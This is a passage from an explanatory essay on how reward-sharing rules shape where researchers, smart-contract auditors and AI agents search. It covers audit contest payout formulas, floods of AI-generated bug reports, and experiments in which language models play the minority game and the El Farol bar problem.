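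If successes are hidden, a researcher who has failed knows only about that failure and puts the probability that the innovation is feasible at 1/5. Under winner-takes-all, this optimism gives no extra reason to continue, because it comes from the possibility that the other researcher has already succeeded and taken the prize. Under equal sharing, a researcher who succeeds after the other still gets $50,000. The average prize from a success is $62,500, and multiplying it by 1/5 and by the 1/2 chance of success if the innovation is feasible gives an expected prize of $6,250. With hidden successes and equal sharing, the chance that somebody finds the innovation is 31 percent, up from 25 percent in the open race.

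In their full model, contestants can work continuously and succeed at a rate $\lambda$ if the innovation is possible. With a prize $w$, an effort cost $c$ and $N$ contestants, hidden equal sharing is best if

$$\frac{\lambda w}{N} > c,$$

which means that a contestant would keep working even if all the others had already succeeded. The open winner-takes-all race is best if $\lambda w/2 < c$, so that even one successful rival would make further effort unprofitable. In between, the sponsor should share the prize equally and stay silent until a certain number of people have succeeded. These results cover contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one.

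Hidden sharing helps only because the contestants don't know whether the innovation is possible and can learn about this from each other. If they knew it was possible, or if their approaches had nothing in common, the open race would be best. The model therefore gives a reason to share credit when a community might abandon a difficult problem too soon. Unlike Kitcher's model, it doesn't describe how researchers choose between problems.

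The additional effort can also be wasted, since a researcher in the example may spend $6,000 looking for something that the other has already found. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, looks for the division that is best for the researchers as a group, including what else they could have done with their time. In Wu's model, everybody learns of a breakthrough immediately and the research ends. Neither winner-takes-all nor equal sharing is efficient in general. Researchers wait for others to do the work if losers get too much, and persist with failing projects for fear of missing out if losers get too little. The efficient payment leaves a loser exactly as well off as if they had spent their time on the best alternative to research.

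Secrecy is especially harmful when researchers could build on each other's work. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* suggests dividing a large project into many small tasks and giving credit for each in proportion to its difficulty. Researchers then have more reason to share partial progress, because they get credit for it before anyone completes the whole project. Mathematicians in the Polymath project similarly combined many small contributions.

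### Results that need replication

Most of these models assign no value to a second success. Collet and Korman acknowledge that one visitor may be unable to collect everything at a site. In science, a finding may be wrong, and a second researcher who reaches it independently makes it more credible, but under the exclusive reward neither researcher would receive anything.

The two-site example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a finding has its full value only if both agents make it, and a fraction $v$ of that value if only one does. Under the split reward, both agents go to the first site, and the total value is 1. Under the exclusive reward, they choose the same site five times in nine, and the expected value is

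$$0.5+0.67v.$$

The exclusive reward is therefore better only if an unconfirmed finding keeps more than three quarters of its value. If the finding keeps half its value, the exclusive reward yields 0.83. In that case, assigning the agents to different sites would avoid all duplication but yield only 0.75, which is less than if both worked on the same problem.

Halac and colleagues note that an open contest with equal sharing can be the best choice if the sponsor values a success by every contestant. But a split reward doesn't ensure the right amount of replication. It rewards a tenth confirmation of an important result as readily as a second, and gives nobody a reason to confirm a minor result if more important problems offer a larger reward.

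A funder could instead treat each replication as a separate project with its own credit. Under the exclusive reward, one person would then get credit for the discovery and another for confirming it. This would only work if the discoverer published first, so that others knew there was something to confirm, but agents in the dispersal game choose their sites simultaneously, without knowing what the others choose.

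## Security audits and bug bounties

An audit contest is a competition to find security flaws in software, usually before its release. The software's owner publishes the code and offers a fixed prize pool. For a few weeks, people search the code and report flaws, and judges decide which reports are valid and which describe the same flaw. Many contests cover smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (Len, 2024) describes a contest in which the blockchain project zkSync offered $1.1 million and one auditor won more than $500,000.

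Only one person needs to find a flaw, as with a scientific discovery, because the owner can then fix it. But auditors can report every flaw they find, whereas researchers often have to choose one problem. Splitting the reward therefore gives auditors no reason to report anything they don't believe. It does affect where they look, because they each earn little for a flaw that many people will find.

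### Code4rena's formula

Code4rena was the platform that introduced these contests for smart contracts. Under the rules in Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of $n$ people who report the same high-risk flaw receives

$$10\times\frac{0.85^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

shares of the prize pool. A medium-risk flaw starts at 3 shares instead of 10. Dividing by $n$ splits the reward equally, and the factor of 0.85 takes away a further 15 percent of the total for each additional finder. A sole finder gets 10 shares, two finders get 4.25 each and three get about 2.41 each.

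In one of Code4rena's examples, one person finds a high-risk flaw alone and 19 people find another. The sole finder receives $4,799 of the $5,000 total, and the 19 share the remaining $201. Without the 0.85 factor and the bonuses, each flaw would have earned $2,500, and each of the 19 would have received about $132.

The bonuses only partly reward finding flaws that few others find. The report that the judges select for the final document earns 30 percent more shares. A tenth of the pool for high- and medium-risk flaws goes to whoever does best on flaws with fewer than five reports, and another tenth goes to whoever finds the most flaws overall. That last bonus counts common and rare flaws equally, so it slightly weakens the incentive to look where others don't.

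An auditor with one entry never gains by withholding a genuine flaw from the contest. Reporting it increases the auditor's own shares and, if others have also found it, reduces the shares they receive.

The 0.85 factor can change where an auditor looks. Suppose five auditors are certain to report an easy high-risk flaw. A sixth has time either to report the same flaw, also with certainty, or to search for a hidden high-risk flaw that nobody else is looking for, with a 10 percent chance of finding it. Under an equal split, the easy flaw earns the sixth auditor 1.67 shares and the hidden one earns 1 share on average. Under Code4rena's formula, the easy flaw earns only 0.74 shares, so the auditor should search for the hidden one. The group then finds 1.1 flaws on average instead of 1.

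### The platforms that remain

Code4rena announced on 13 May 2026 that it would close after completing its current contests, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*. The security company Immunefi is taking on Code4rena's bug bounty customers, as AMBCrypto reports in *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026).

Its rivals use similar formulas with a slightly smaller penalty. Under one such formula, given in CodeHawks' *Payouts*, each of the $n$ finders of a high-risk flaw receives $5\times 0.9^{n-1}/n$ shares, and a medium-risk flaw starts at 1 share instead of 5. In CodeHawks' example, three auditors compete for $30,000 and find six flaws between them. One auditor reports four flaws but receives only $5,490, because both of the others also found the only high-risk flaw among those four. Another reports three flaws, including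 a high-risk one that nobody else found, and receives $11,850.

A third platform, Cantina, publishes a formula that doesn't match its own examples. The formula divides the 10 points for a high-severity flaw by $1+0.8(n-1)$, so two finders would get 5.56 points each and three would get 3.85 each. In the examples, they get 4.5 and 2.7, the same values that CodeHawks' 0.9 factor would produce. The same two examples appear in Cantina's older page, *Prize-pot Distribution*, so the printed formula is probably the mistake.

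The security company Sherlock also used the 0.9 factor, but it may be abandoning contests. It still listed contests among its services in August 2026, when it launched Audit Engine, which combines AI systems and human researchers in one review. By October, Sherlock had moved the contest rules to a section of its documentation index labelled as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine.

AgentArena, a platform run by the blockchain company Nethermind, holds contests between AI agents. Under the rules in Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*, a high-severity flaw starts with a weight of 16 and a medium-severity one with 8. Each duplicate report lowers the weight by 1, to a minimum of 4 for a high-severity flaw and 2 for a medium-severity one. The agents that found the flaw share its reward equally, regardless of which one reported it first.

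In Nethermind's example, five flaws have a total weight of 56 and the prize pool is 100 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, so each unit of weight is worth 100/56, or about 1.786 USDC. Nethermind's page gives this value as 1.6949, which is 100/59, but the payments listed there are based on the correct value. An agent that finds a high-severity flaw alone receives 28.57 USDC, while six agents that find another such flaw receive 3.27 USDC each. Nethermind was still inviting customers and agent developers to join the platform in July 2026.

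The table compares what each finder of a high-severity flaw receives, as a percentage of what a sole finder would.

| Finders | Equal split | 0.9 factor | 0.85 factor | AgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 27 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Small differences between these rules can change which flaw an agent should look for. In the example with the hidden flaw, the 0.9 factor makes the hidden flaw a slightly better choice, since it pays 10 percent of a sole finder's reward on average and the easy one pays 9.8 percent. On AgentArena, the sixth agent would expect a weight of 1.6 from the hidden flaw and 1.83 from the easy one, so it should choose the easy one, as the others did.

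A larger penalty also makes it more important for judges to recognise duplicates correctly. If two reports describe the same high-risk flaw, Code4rena's formula gives each auditor 4.25 shares, but if the judges treat them as separate flaws, each gets 10. Auditors therefore have good reason to argue that their reports are different. CodeHawks counts two reports as duplicates if they have the same root cause, even when the auditors describe different consequences and assign different severities. Code4rena's judges could reduce an auditor's share to 25, 50 or 75 percent if the report identified the flaw but missed its most serious consequence.

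### What a clone earns

These formulas are also meant to discourage clones. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* explains that several reports of the same flaw earn fewer points in total than one report, which penalises anyone who submits it under several identities. This is true if nobody else has found the flaw, but if somebody has, a clone can still be profitable because it takes shares from the rival.

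The table shows the fraction of a sole finder's reward that an owner collects with one entry and with two.

| | No rival: one entry | No rival: two entries | One rival: one entry | One rival: two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 factor | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 factor | 1 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.482 |
| AgentArena, high severity | 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

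To see when a clone pays in general, write $r$ for the penalty factor and $m$ for the number of rivals who report the flaw. One entry earns $r^m/(m+1)$ and two entries earn $2r^{m+1}/(m+2)$. A clone therefore multiplies the owner's reward by

$$\frac{2r(m+1)}{m+2}.$$

With Code4rena's factor of 0.85, the owner of a clone loses 15 percent if there are no rivals, but gains 13 percent if there is one and 42 percent if there are four. The factor would have to be below 0.75 to make a clone unprofitable against one rival, and no higher than 0.5 to make it unprofitable against any number of rivals. At 0.5, three honest finders of the same flaw would each get only about 8 percent of a sole finder's reward. The exclusive reward is the extreme case. It makes clones worthless, but it also pays nothing to two auditors who independently find the same critical flaw.

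An owner usually has to decide whether to add a clone without knowing if a rival has found the same flaw. With at most one possible rival, a clone is profitable under the 0.85 factor only if the chance of a rival is above about 73 percent, so the formula discourages clones mainly for flaws that are hard to find. It also limits how many clones are worth adding. With one rival, the owner's third entry would lower their reward from 0.482 to 0.461, while under an equal split each additional entry would raise it.

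These figures describe shares, but the effect on money differs because the contest pays out the whole pool. If a contest turns up two high-risk flaws, each with one finder, both finders have 10 shares and receive half the pool. If one of them enters a clone, that finder and the clone together have 8.5 of the 18.5 shares and receive 46 percent of the pool, which is 8 percent less than before. If the contest turned up only one flaw, a sole finder would receive everything with or without a clone, so the penalty works best in contests with many valid findings.

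Running an AI agent several times may raise coverage, because the runs may find different flaws and the owner can combine them in one entry. Entering clones of the agent doesn't raise coverage if they all repeat the same report.

### Paying only the first reporter

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, often in software already in use. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. As with the priority rule in science, this works much like an equal split if everyone is equally fast.

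When some auditors are faster than others, paying only the first to report a flaw can produce better coverage. Suppose two auditors can both find an easy flaw, but one is always faster. A hidden flaw carries the same reward, and the slower auditor has a 30 percent chance of finding it. Under an equal split, the slower auditor expects half the reward from the easy flaw and 30 percent from the hidden one, so both look for the easy flaw. If only the first reporter is paid, the slower auditor would earn nothing from the easy flaw and looks for the hidden one instead. The famous researcher's extra credit similarly gives people a reason to work on different problems.

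The disadvantage is that taking time to work carefully lowers an auditor's expected reward. Suppose an auditor has found a flaw and wants three days to confirm it and write a clear report, and each day there is a 10 percent chance that somebody else reports it first. Waiting lowers the expected reward by 27 percent. In a contest that splits the reward and ignores submission times, the auditor loses nothing by waiting, as long as the report arrives before the deadline.

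But speed matters when a flaw puts users at risk. Code4rena made an exception for certain critical flaws in live software. For these, only people who followed its procedure for prompt reporting could be paid from the pool. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) combined splitting with a reward for speed in a contest for the Fusaka upgrade. Flaws reported in the first week earned double points, and those reported in the second week earned 1.5 times the points.

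Sherlock's contest rules reserve 3 percent of the payouts for the first person to report each flaw, but this encourages speed less than it seems to. The first reporter receives only as many shares of this pot as one of the flaw's finders would under the ordinary formula, so being first to report a flaw that many people find earns little. In Sherlock's example, $2,292 of a $3,000 pot goes to the only finder of a high-severity flaw, who would have been first at any speed.

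### Duplicates and false reports from AI tools

AI tools have made it much easier to search software for flaws and to write reports about them. As a result, many people report the same real flaws, and many report flaws that don't exist. Duplicate reports of a real flaw are still accurate, and their number suggests how easily an attacker could find it, while false reports only take up reviewers' time.

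Linux is the clearest example of the first problem. In 2026, its creator, Linus Torvalds, said that duplicates from people running the same AI tools on the same code had made its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports, using figures from Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau, that the list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day, most of them solid findings.

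The private list made the duplication worse because reporters could not see what others had submitted. Under the Linux project's new guidance, people should generally treat flaws found with AI as public and send them directly to the relevant maintainers. Torvalds argues that such flaws are hardly secret, since somebody else has probably found them too. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* describes an exception for serious, actively exploitable flaws. Reports should also include evidence that the flaw is reproducible and ideally a tested fix, which is useful even if the flaw is already known.

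Cluley (2026) reports in *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop* that many of the AI-generated reports Apple received described flaws that didn't exist. But 9to5Mac noticed that Apple's iOS 26.6 update credited real fixes to Claude, Codex and other AI tools and labs more often than any earlier release its writer had seen.

Apple responded in June 2026 by limiting how many reports a researcher can have open at once, as Ticong (2026) describes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days, although 9to5Mac quotes Apple as saying they can easily request an increase. The limit affects true and false reports alike. The security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions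 After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that the limit stopped Bynario from submitting that flaw, and that Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* learned of the case.

A limit on submissions gives researchers a new reason to avoid duplicates. Without one, someone with 50 findings can submit them all, including those that others have probably reported. If they can submit only a few, they should choose the findings most likely to be valid, serious and new. A researcher who cannot tell which findings are new may still choose badly.

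GitHub now gives more weight to researchers' track records when choosing who can take part in its bug bounty programmes. In May 2026, it asked for a working demonstration of each flaw and said that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that researchers in its public programme would need a minimum "signal" score on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that rates the quality of people's past reports. It also replaced reward ranges with fixed amounts, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Invited researchers can earn roughly three to four times as much in a separate programme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

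Lower payments for duplicates would do little to stop either kind of unwanted report, because they affect what people search for. Once somebody has a finding, the search is over and submitting it takes almost no effort. GitHub pays $2,000 for a medium-severity flaw, so a report with a 1 percent chance of earning that reward is worth $20 on average, which is probably more than it costs to produce with an AI tool. Even if ten people had to share the reward, the report would still be worth $2. A program can influence what people submit by charging for invalid reports or requiring a minimum record of valid ones.

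Sherlock has tried both of these. It once charged auditors for invalid reports, then dropped the charge and instead paid only auditors who had submitted at least two valid reports and had at least 20 percent of their reports judged valid, counting contests from July 2023 onwards. Sherlock said it was receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest, so the problem is older than the recent flood.

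The 20 percent rule may also weaken the incentive to search where others don't. Each valid report allows an auditor to submit up to four invalid ones without losing payment. A common flaw that earns only a few cents can still be worth finding, because it counts as much toward the 20 percent as a rare one does.

### Do payment rules change what auditors search for?

No study seems to directly compare what auditors search for under different payment rules. Len argues that contests encourage auditors to look for the kinds of high-severity flaw they specialise in and then move on, so code that seems unlikely to contain one may never be read thoroughly. He notes that a common low-severity flaw can pay each finder less than $1. His argument fits the formulas, but he offers no data on which code auditors read. He was also writing for Runtime Verification, whose website carries his advice to spend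 at least half of the initial security budget on a dedicated audit company.

The closest data are in Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024), which covers about three years of Code4rena contests. For each contest, Consensys Diligence calculated the smallest group of participants who together found every reported flaw. The other participants added no coverage. The number of people credited with findings nearly doubled over the period, but the size of this smallest group stayed about the same.

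Consensys Diligence takes this as a strong sign that contests could spend their money more efficiently. The finding also suggests that the duplicate penalty didn't make the additional auditors spread out enough to find many flaws that a small group would have missed. But the data can't show what would have happened without the penalty, and a contest may have had few flaws left to find. The smallest group can also be identified only after the contest. When Consensys Diligence removed the most skilled auditors from the data, the first few removals caused the greatest loss, but the remaining participants still added value.

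In Sherlock's data for 2025, findings made by only one person were rare in contests with more than 400 competitors, and the researcher with the most had 30. That number alone is weak evidence about incentives, since some auditors would find unusual flaws under any payment rule.

Similar doubts apply to contests between AI agents. Nethermind's *AgentArena Case Study* (2026) describes three AgentArena competitions that Nethermind ran on code from Lido, a cryptocurrency service that lets people earn returns on deposited coins. In results dated March 2026, the agents found six medium-severity and eight low-severity flaws, even though the project had already been audited extensively. Only one agent found one of the most important flaws, which could silently disable a protection against bad exchange rates.

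Nethermind says competition encourages agents to explore different parts of the code, but it links that finding to better documentation, which the agents received before the last competition. An agent has no reason to avoid common flaws unless its instructions mention the reward or its developer has adjusted it to earn more. The payment rule would therefore mostly influence agents through their developers, who can see which findings paid well and change their agents for the next contest. The agents finished searching within a day, while the human reviewers needed two or three days to check the results.

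Different methods can find different flaws even without a penalty for duplicates. Sherlock tested Audit Engine on code from the blockchain project Polygon, with more than 200 participants and AI systems. AI auditors had some of the broadest coverage, but no single approach came close to finding every flaw. Sherlock reports 217 valid findings and a guaranteed reward pool of more than $100,000. The count may include duplicates, as such counts often do. Zellic, which owned Code4rena, warns that 20 reported findings can turn out to be one flaw.

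Audit Engine also measures each participant's incremental contribution, or how much they added to the combined result. Sherlock presents this as a guide for choosing participants in later reviews. Choosing them this way could reward unusual methods even if the payment for each flaw did not. If the measure were used to set payments, it would be a marginal-contribution reward, which could be too severe because two participants who found the same critical flaw would both earn nothing for it.

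## The minority game played by language models

Developers who adjust their AI agents after each audit contest are trying to predict where everyone else will look next time. If they all draw the same lesson from the last contest, their agents will all look in the same place. Two simple games, the El Farol bar and the minority game, isolate this problem, and researchers have recently had language models play both.

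The economist Brian Arthur introduced the El Farol bar problem in 1994, naming it after a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is fun if no more than about 60 percent of the regulars turn up, and unpleasant otherwise. Each week, the regulars all decide at the same time whether to go, knowing only how many people came in earlier weeks. If they all believe the same forecast, it will be wrong, because regulars who all expect an empty bar will fill it. Arthur's simulated regulars each kept several rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and followed whichever had worked best. Attendance stayed near the threshold without ever settling there (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026, *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*).

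Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced this to a game in which an odd number of players each pick side A or B, and everyone on the side with fewer players wins a point.

The minority game differs from a split reward because neither side is correct independently of the players' choices. A side wins only because fewer players chose it, so the only useful information is what the others will do. Mann and Helbing's minority rewards, by contrast, go to agents who are right when most others are wrong, so information about the outcome still matters.

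The payoff also drops abruptly once more than half the players choose the same side. If five of 11 players are on A, all five win, but if a sixth joins them, all six lose. Under a split reward, a sixth correct agent would only reduce each share from a fifth to a sixth of the reward. In the minority game, a player in a majority of ten does no worse than one in a majority of six, but the group does worse because it has one winner instead of five.

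### Measuring how badly a group crowds

Neither side has a lasting advantage, so on average about half the players choose each. What matters to the group is how far attendance swings from round to round. The usual measure counts each player on A as +1 and each player on B as −1, adds them up, and divides the variance of this sum by the number of players. If everyone flips a coin, the result is 1. A lower value means that the players spread out better than chance, and a higher one means that they crowd. If they always all chose the same side, and chose A half the time, the variance per player would equal the size of the group. (Some physicists count only the players on one side, which makes every value a quarter as large.)

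Challet and Zhang's players remember which side won in each of the last $m$ rounds. There are $2^m$ possible histories, or eight if the players remember three rounds. A strategy is a table that assigns a side to every history. Each player receives a few random strategies at the start and always uses the one that would have won most often so far.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found that the variance per player depends almost entirely on the ratio of possible histories to players, $2^m/N$. In their games with 101 players who had two strategies each, players with short memories crowded much more than coin-flippers would. The variance was lowest, and below the coin-flipping value, with a memory of six rounds. It then rose slowly back towards that value as memories grew longer. Across groups of different sizes, the variance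 per player was lowest when the ratio was about 0.5.

Adding players therefore makes crowding worse unless their memories also grow. For a fixed short memory, the variance per player rises in proportion to the number of players. No player with such a short memory wins more than half the time, because the recent history they all use contains no information about which side will win next. With memories of six rounds or more, some of the 101 players won more than half the time.

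### Why short memories cause crowding

When a particular history first comes up in a large group where each agent has two strategies, the strategies have no record for it, so the group splits almost evenly and, say, A wins by a small margin. Every strategy that prescribes A for this history then gains a point.

When the same history occurs again, a player chooses A if either of their two strategies prescribes it. Only the quarter of players whose strategies both prescribe B choose B, so about 76 of 101 players choose A, whereas coin-flippers would usually be within about five players of an even split. B wins, the strategies that prescribe B catch up in score, and the group splits almost evenly the third time. The fourth time, players crowd onto one side again. By this reasoning, the variance per player would be around 13 in a group of 101.

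This happens because there are so few histories that the players' strategies have much the same entries for each. Longer memories give each strategy more entries, so the players' strategies have less in common. However, a strategy with hundreds of entries can't be well suited to the other players' choices on all of them, so very long memories produce results close to coin-flipping. Players spread out best when there are roughly as many histories as players.

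Copying the best player is especially harmful when the copies are exact. In one experiment, Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one. When the copies sometimes received a new random strategy, the swings in attendance became smaller over time. When the copies were exact, all the players eventually had the same strategies and differed only in their scores for them. Challet and Zhang report "tremendous waste" in this case. A group of agents that all run one language model resembles this population of exact copies.

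### The share at which a stronger model stops winning

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ask how much an agent gains from using the best model when many competitors use it too. In their version of the minority game, a share $f$ of the agents run a stronger model and the rest run a weaker one. After any given history, each weaker agent slightly favours one side, say A, and chooses it with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Each stronger agent detects this bias and chooses B with probability $q$.

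Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q = 0.8$, and ten of about 100 agents run the stronger model. Of the 90 weaker agents, 54 choose A and 36 choose B, while two of the stronger ones choose A and eight choose B. B wins because fewer agents chose it, so the stronger agents win 80 percent of the time and the weaker ones 40 percent. If 50 agents run the stronger model, 40 agents choose A and 60 choose B. A now wins, so the stronger agents win only 20 percent of the time and the weaker ones 60 percent.

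The advantage ends when the two sides are equal. A's lead over B, as a fraction of the whole group, is

$$D(f) = 2\varepsilon(1-f) - (2q-1)f.$$

The first term is the weaker agents' lean towards A, and the second is the stronger agents' lean towards B. Setting $D$ to zero gives

$$f^* = \frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon+2q-1},$$

which is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, in this example. A more reliable model reaches this point sooner. If $q$ were 1, the advantage would end when only a sixth of the agents had the stronger model.

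Chong and colleagues give winners +1 and losers −1, and define the advantage as the difference between the two groups' average payoffs. With many agents, the advantage is 0.8 up to $f^*$ and −0.8 beyond it. With few agents, chance makes the change more gradual, and with 11 the advantage ends at a share of about 0.30 instead of 0.25.

This is the herding prediction, in which every stronger agent follows the same rule without accounting for the others doing the same. Under the sharing prediction, the stronger agents split between A and B so that B always stays just short of half. With 50 stronger agents in the group, 30 would choose B and win, and 20 would choose A and lose. The stronger agents' advantage would be $2\varepsilon/f$, or 0.4, which shrinks as $f$ grows but never becomes negative. None of the 20 could gain by switching to B, because B would then have the majority. But if the stronger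 agents all choose at once, nothing determines which 20 of them should lose.

Beyond $f^*$, a more reliable model does not raise the stronger agents' maximum earnings, because they already occupy every available place on the winning side.

Coin flips could turn herding into sharing. If each stronger agent replaces its choice with a coin flip some of the time, the group leans less heavily towards B. To keep an advantage, it has to do this with a probability above

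$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon(1-f)}{(2q-1)f},$$

which is 2/3 when half the agents have the stronger model and 8/9 when three quarters do. A fixed rate only postpones the loss. Agents that flipped a coin a third of the time would move $f^*$ from 0.25 to 0.33.

### Eleven Gemini agents

Chong and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 agents, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. In each round, the prompt gave each agent the rules, the last three winning sides, its own last three choices and payoffs, and its total score, but not which models the other agents were using. The agent wrote at most three sentences of reasoning and then chose a side. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis covers the last 50.

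The table compares the stronger model's measured advantage with the two predictions, calculated for a group of 11.

| Agents with the stronger model | Share | Measured advantage | Herding | Sharing | Variance per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | 1.60 |

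The results are much closer to herding. With six agents using the stronger model, the advantage had become a clear loss, whereas sharing would have produced a gain. Eleven agents using the stronger model did worst, losing an average of 0.40 points a round with a variance per agent of 2.59. Eleven agents using the weaker model lost 0.26, about what agents flipping coins would lose.

The advantage fell below 0.05, which Chong and colleagues treat as zero, at a share of about 0.13. They estimated $\varepsilon$ as 0.039 from games among the weaker agents alone and $q$ as 0.737 from games with a single stronger agent. With these estimates, the formula for $f^*$ predicted a share of 0.14. The close match is weak evidence, because with so few rounds the prediction could easily have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

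It is also unclear whether the stronger model was responding to the weaker agents. Six agents that share any predictable rule will tend to form the majority, whichever side the rule favours. Chong and colleagues calculate that a rule unrelated to the crowd would have led to a loss of 0.28 with six stronger agents, almost the same as the herding prediction. The stronger agents chose against the crowd's lean 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from an unrelated rule and 60 percent from herding. A lone stronger agent's advantage of 0.11 had a standard error of 0.13, so it may have been due to chance.

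The evidence that the stronger agents acted alike is better. In the mixed groups, their choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, even though they were also copies of one model. Copies of one model therefore crowd only if they react predictably to the history, and the stronger model was more predictable in this test.

In a second version of the game, the prompt gave every agent a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in the games with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in the games with six, but hardly changed in the games with three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage. With six of them, their loss shrank from 0.33 to 0.24, but this result comes from a single game. The lone stronger agent went from an advantage of 0.11 to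 a disadvantage of 0.04.

The stronger agents' choices matched the rule of choosing A whenever the number was below one half 58 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 percent, which suggests that they followed the rule for about a sixth of their choices. With the estimated values of $\varepsilon$ and $q$, six stronger agents would have to randomise about 86 percent of the time to keep an advantage. The experiment therefore shows only that these models randomised too little when given a way to do it, not that randomising fails.

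Chong and colleagues used one pair of models, one prompt and one to three games for each setting, and they tried no shares between 0.27 and 0.55, so their test can't establish where the reversal begins. They also didn't test a group of the same size running a mid-range model, which would help separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of agents sharing it.

### Language models at the bar

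Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that could serve one or two of them. An agent scored +1 if it made a request and there was room, or if it held back and too many others made requests. Otherwise it scored −1. The 43 games each lasted 30 to 100 rounds, and the agents saw how many requests had been made in recent rounds.

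When four agents shared a resource with room for two, large models overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds and small models did so in 53.8 percent. The large models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the small models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Agents that each requested the resource at random half the time would have overloaded it in 31 percent of rounds.

That benchmark makes the models look worse than they were, because an agent lost a point if it held back when there was room. At the symmetric equilibrium for this scoring, each of the four agents makes a request about 65 percent of the time, and together they overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The small models were close to this, and only the large ones overloaded the resource more often than self-interested agents would. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the strategy that earns the most points can differ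 from the safest one, and that other differences between the games may partly explain the gap between large and small models.

The researchers also gave the agents personalities. In games with three agents and a resource that had room for one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 percent of rounds and optimists in 89 percent. Telling agents to be different doesn't make them choose differently if they all interpret the instruction in the same way. Agents that were all told to do the opposite of what most people would do still overloaded the resource in 70 percent of rounds.

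Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents moved one step at a time and could message others nearby. Those inside learned that the bar was uncomfortable if at least 12 agents were there. Over ten runs of 1,000 steps each, attendance rose and settled slightly above 12.

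The agents responded to crowding. Those inside stayed in 76.5 percent of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Agents outside were more likely to wait when it was crowded. But the prompt set no goal and offered no points, so the experiment can't show how well the agents would spread out if they were rewarded for it. They seem to have gone to the bar partly for company. When Takata and colleagues changed the bar to a library, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in.

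Identical agents can also use messages to take on different roles. In an additional run with different starting positions, Takata and colleagues saw several groups agree to leave, so that the bar was comfortable for the agents who stayed.

Seeing other agents' past choices is less helpful. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, studied ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in six games, including El Farol. In that game, an agent that went to the bar earned 10 points if fewer than seven agents went and lost 2 otherwise, while an agent that stayed at home earned 1. After each of the 20 rounds, every agent learned the total attendance. Ilami and Heydari varied how many of the other agents' individual choices each agent could also see.

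The group's score, which counts later rounds slightly less, averaged 192 when agents saw no individual choices and 125 when they saw all of them. Both are far below the best outcome of 821, which the group would have scored if exactly six agents had gone to the bar every time. Agents who saw all the choices did no better than if nobody had ever gone, which would have scored 128. The symmetric equilibrium, where going to the bar and staying home give the same average reward, also scores 128.

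The average score also depended on which agents could see each other. With 40 links between agents, it was 163 when a few well-connected agents had most of the links and 110 when the agents formed two tight clusters with a narrow connection. Agents tended to move away from the choices they had just seen their peers make, which is sensible for one agent but can make a group swing back and forth when many do it. This explanation resembles the one for players with short memories, though Ilami and Heydari did not test it separately from other possible causes. They used only one small model for all 1,080 games, and told it that going to the bar was usually the better choice.

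### Trading agents that think alike

Agents in the minority game gain nothing by agreeing, but in a market agreement can be useful if the traders are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines both possibilities with language models that trade a single asset.

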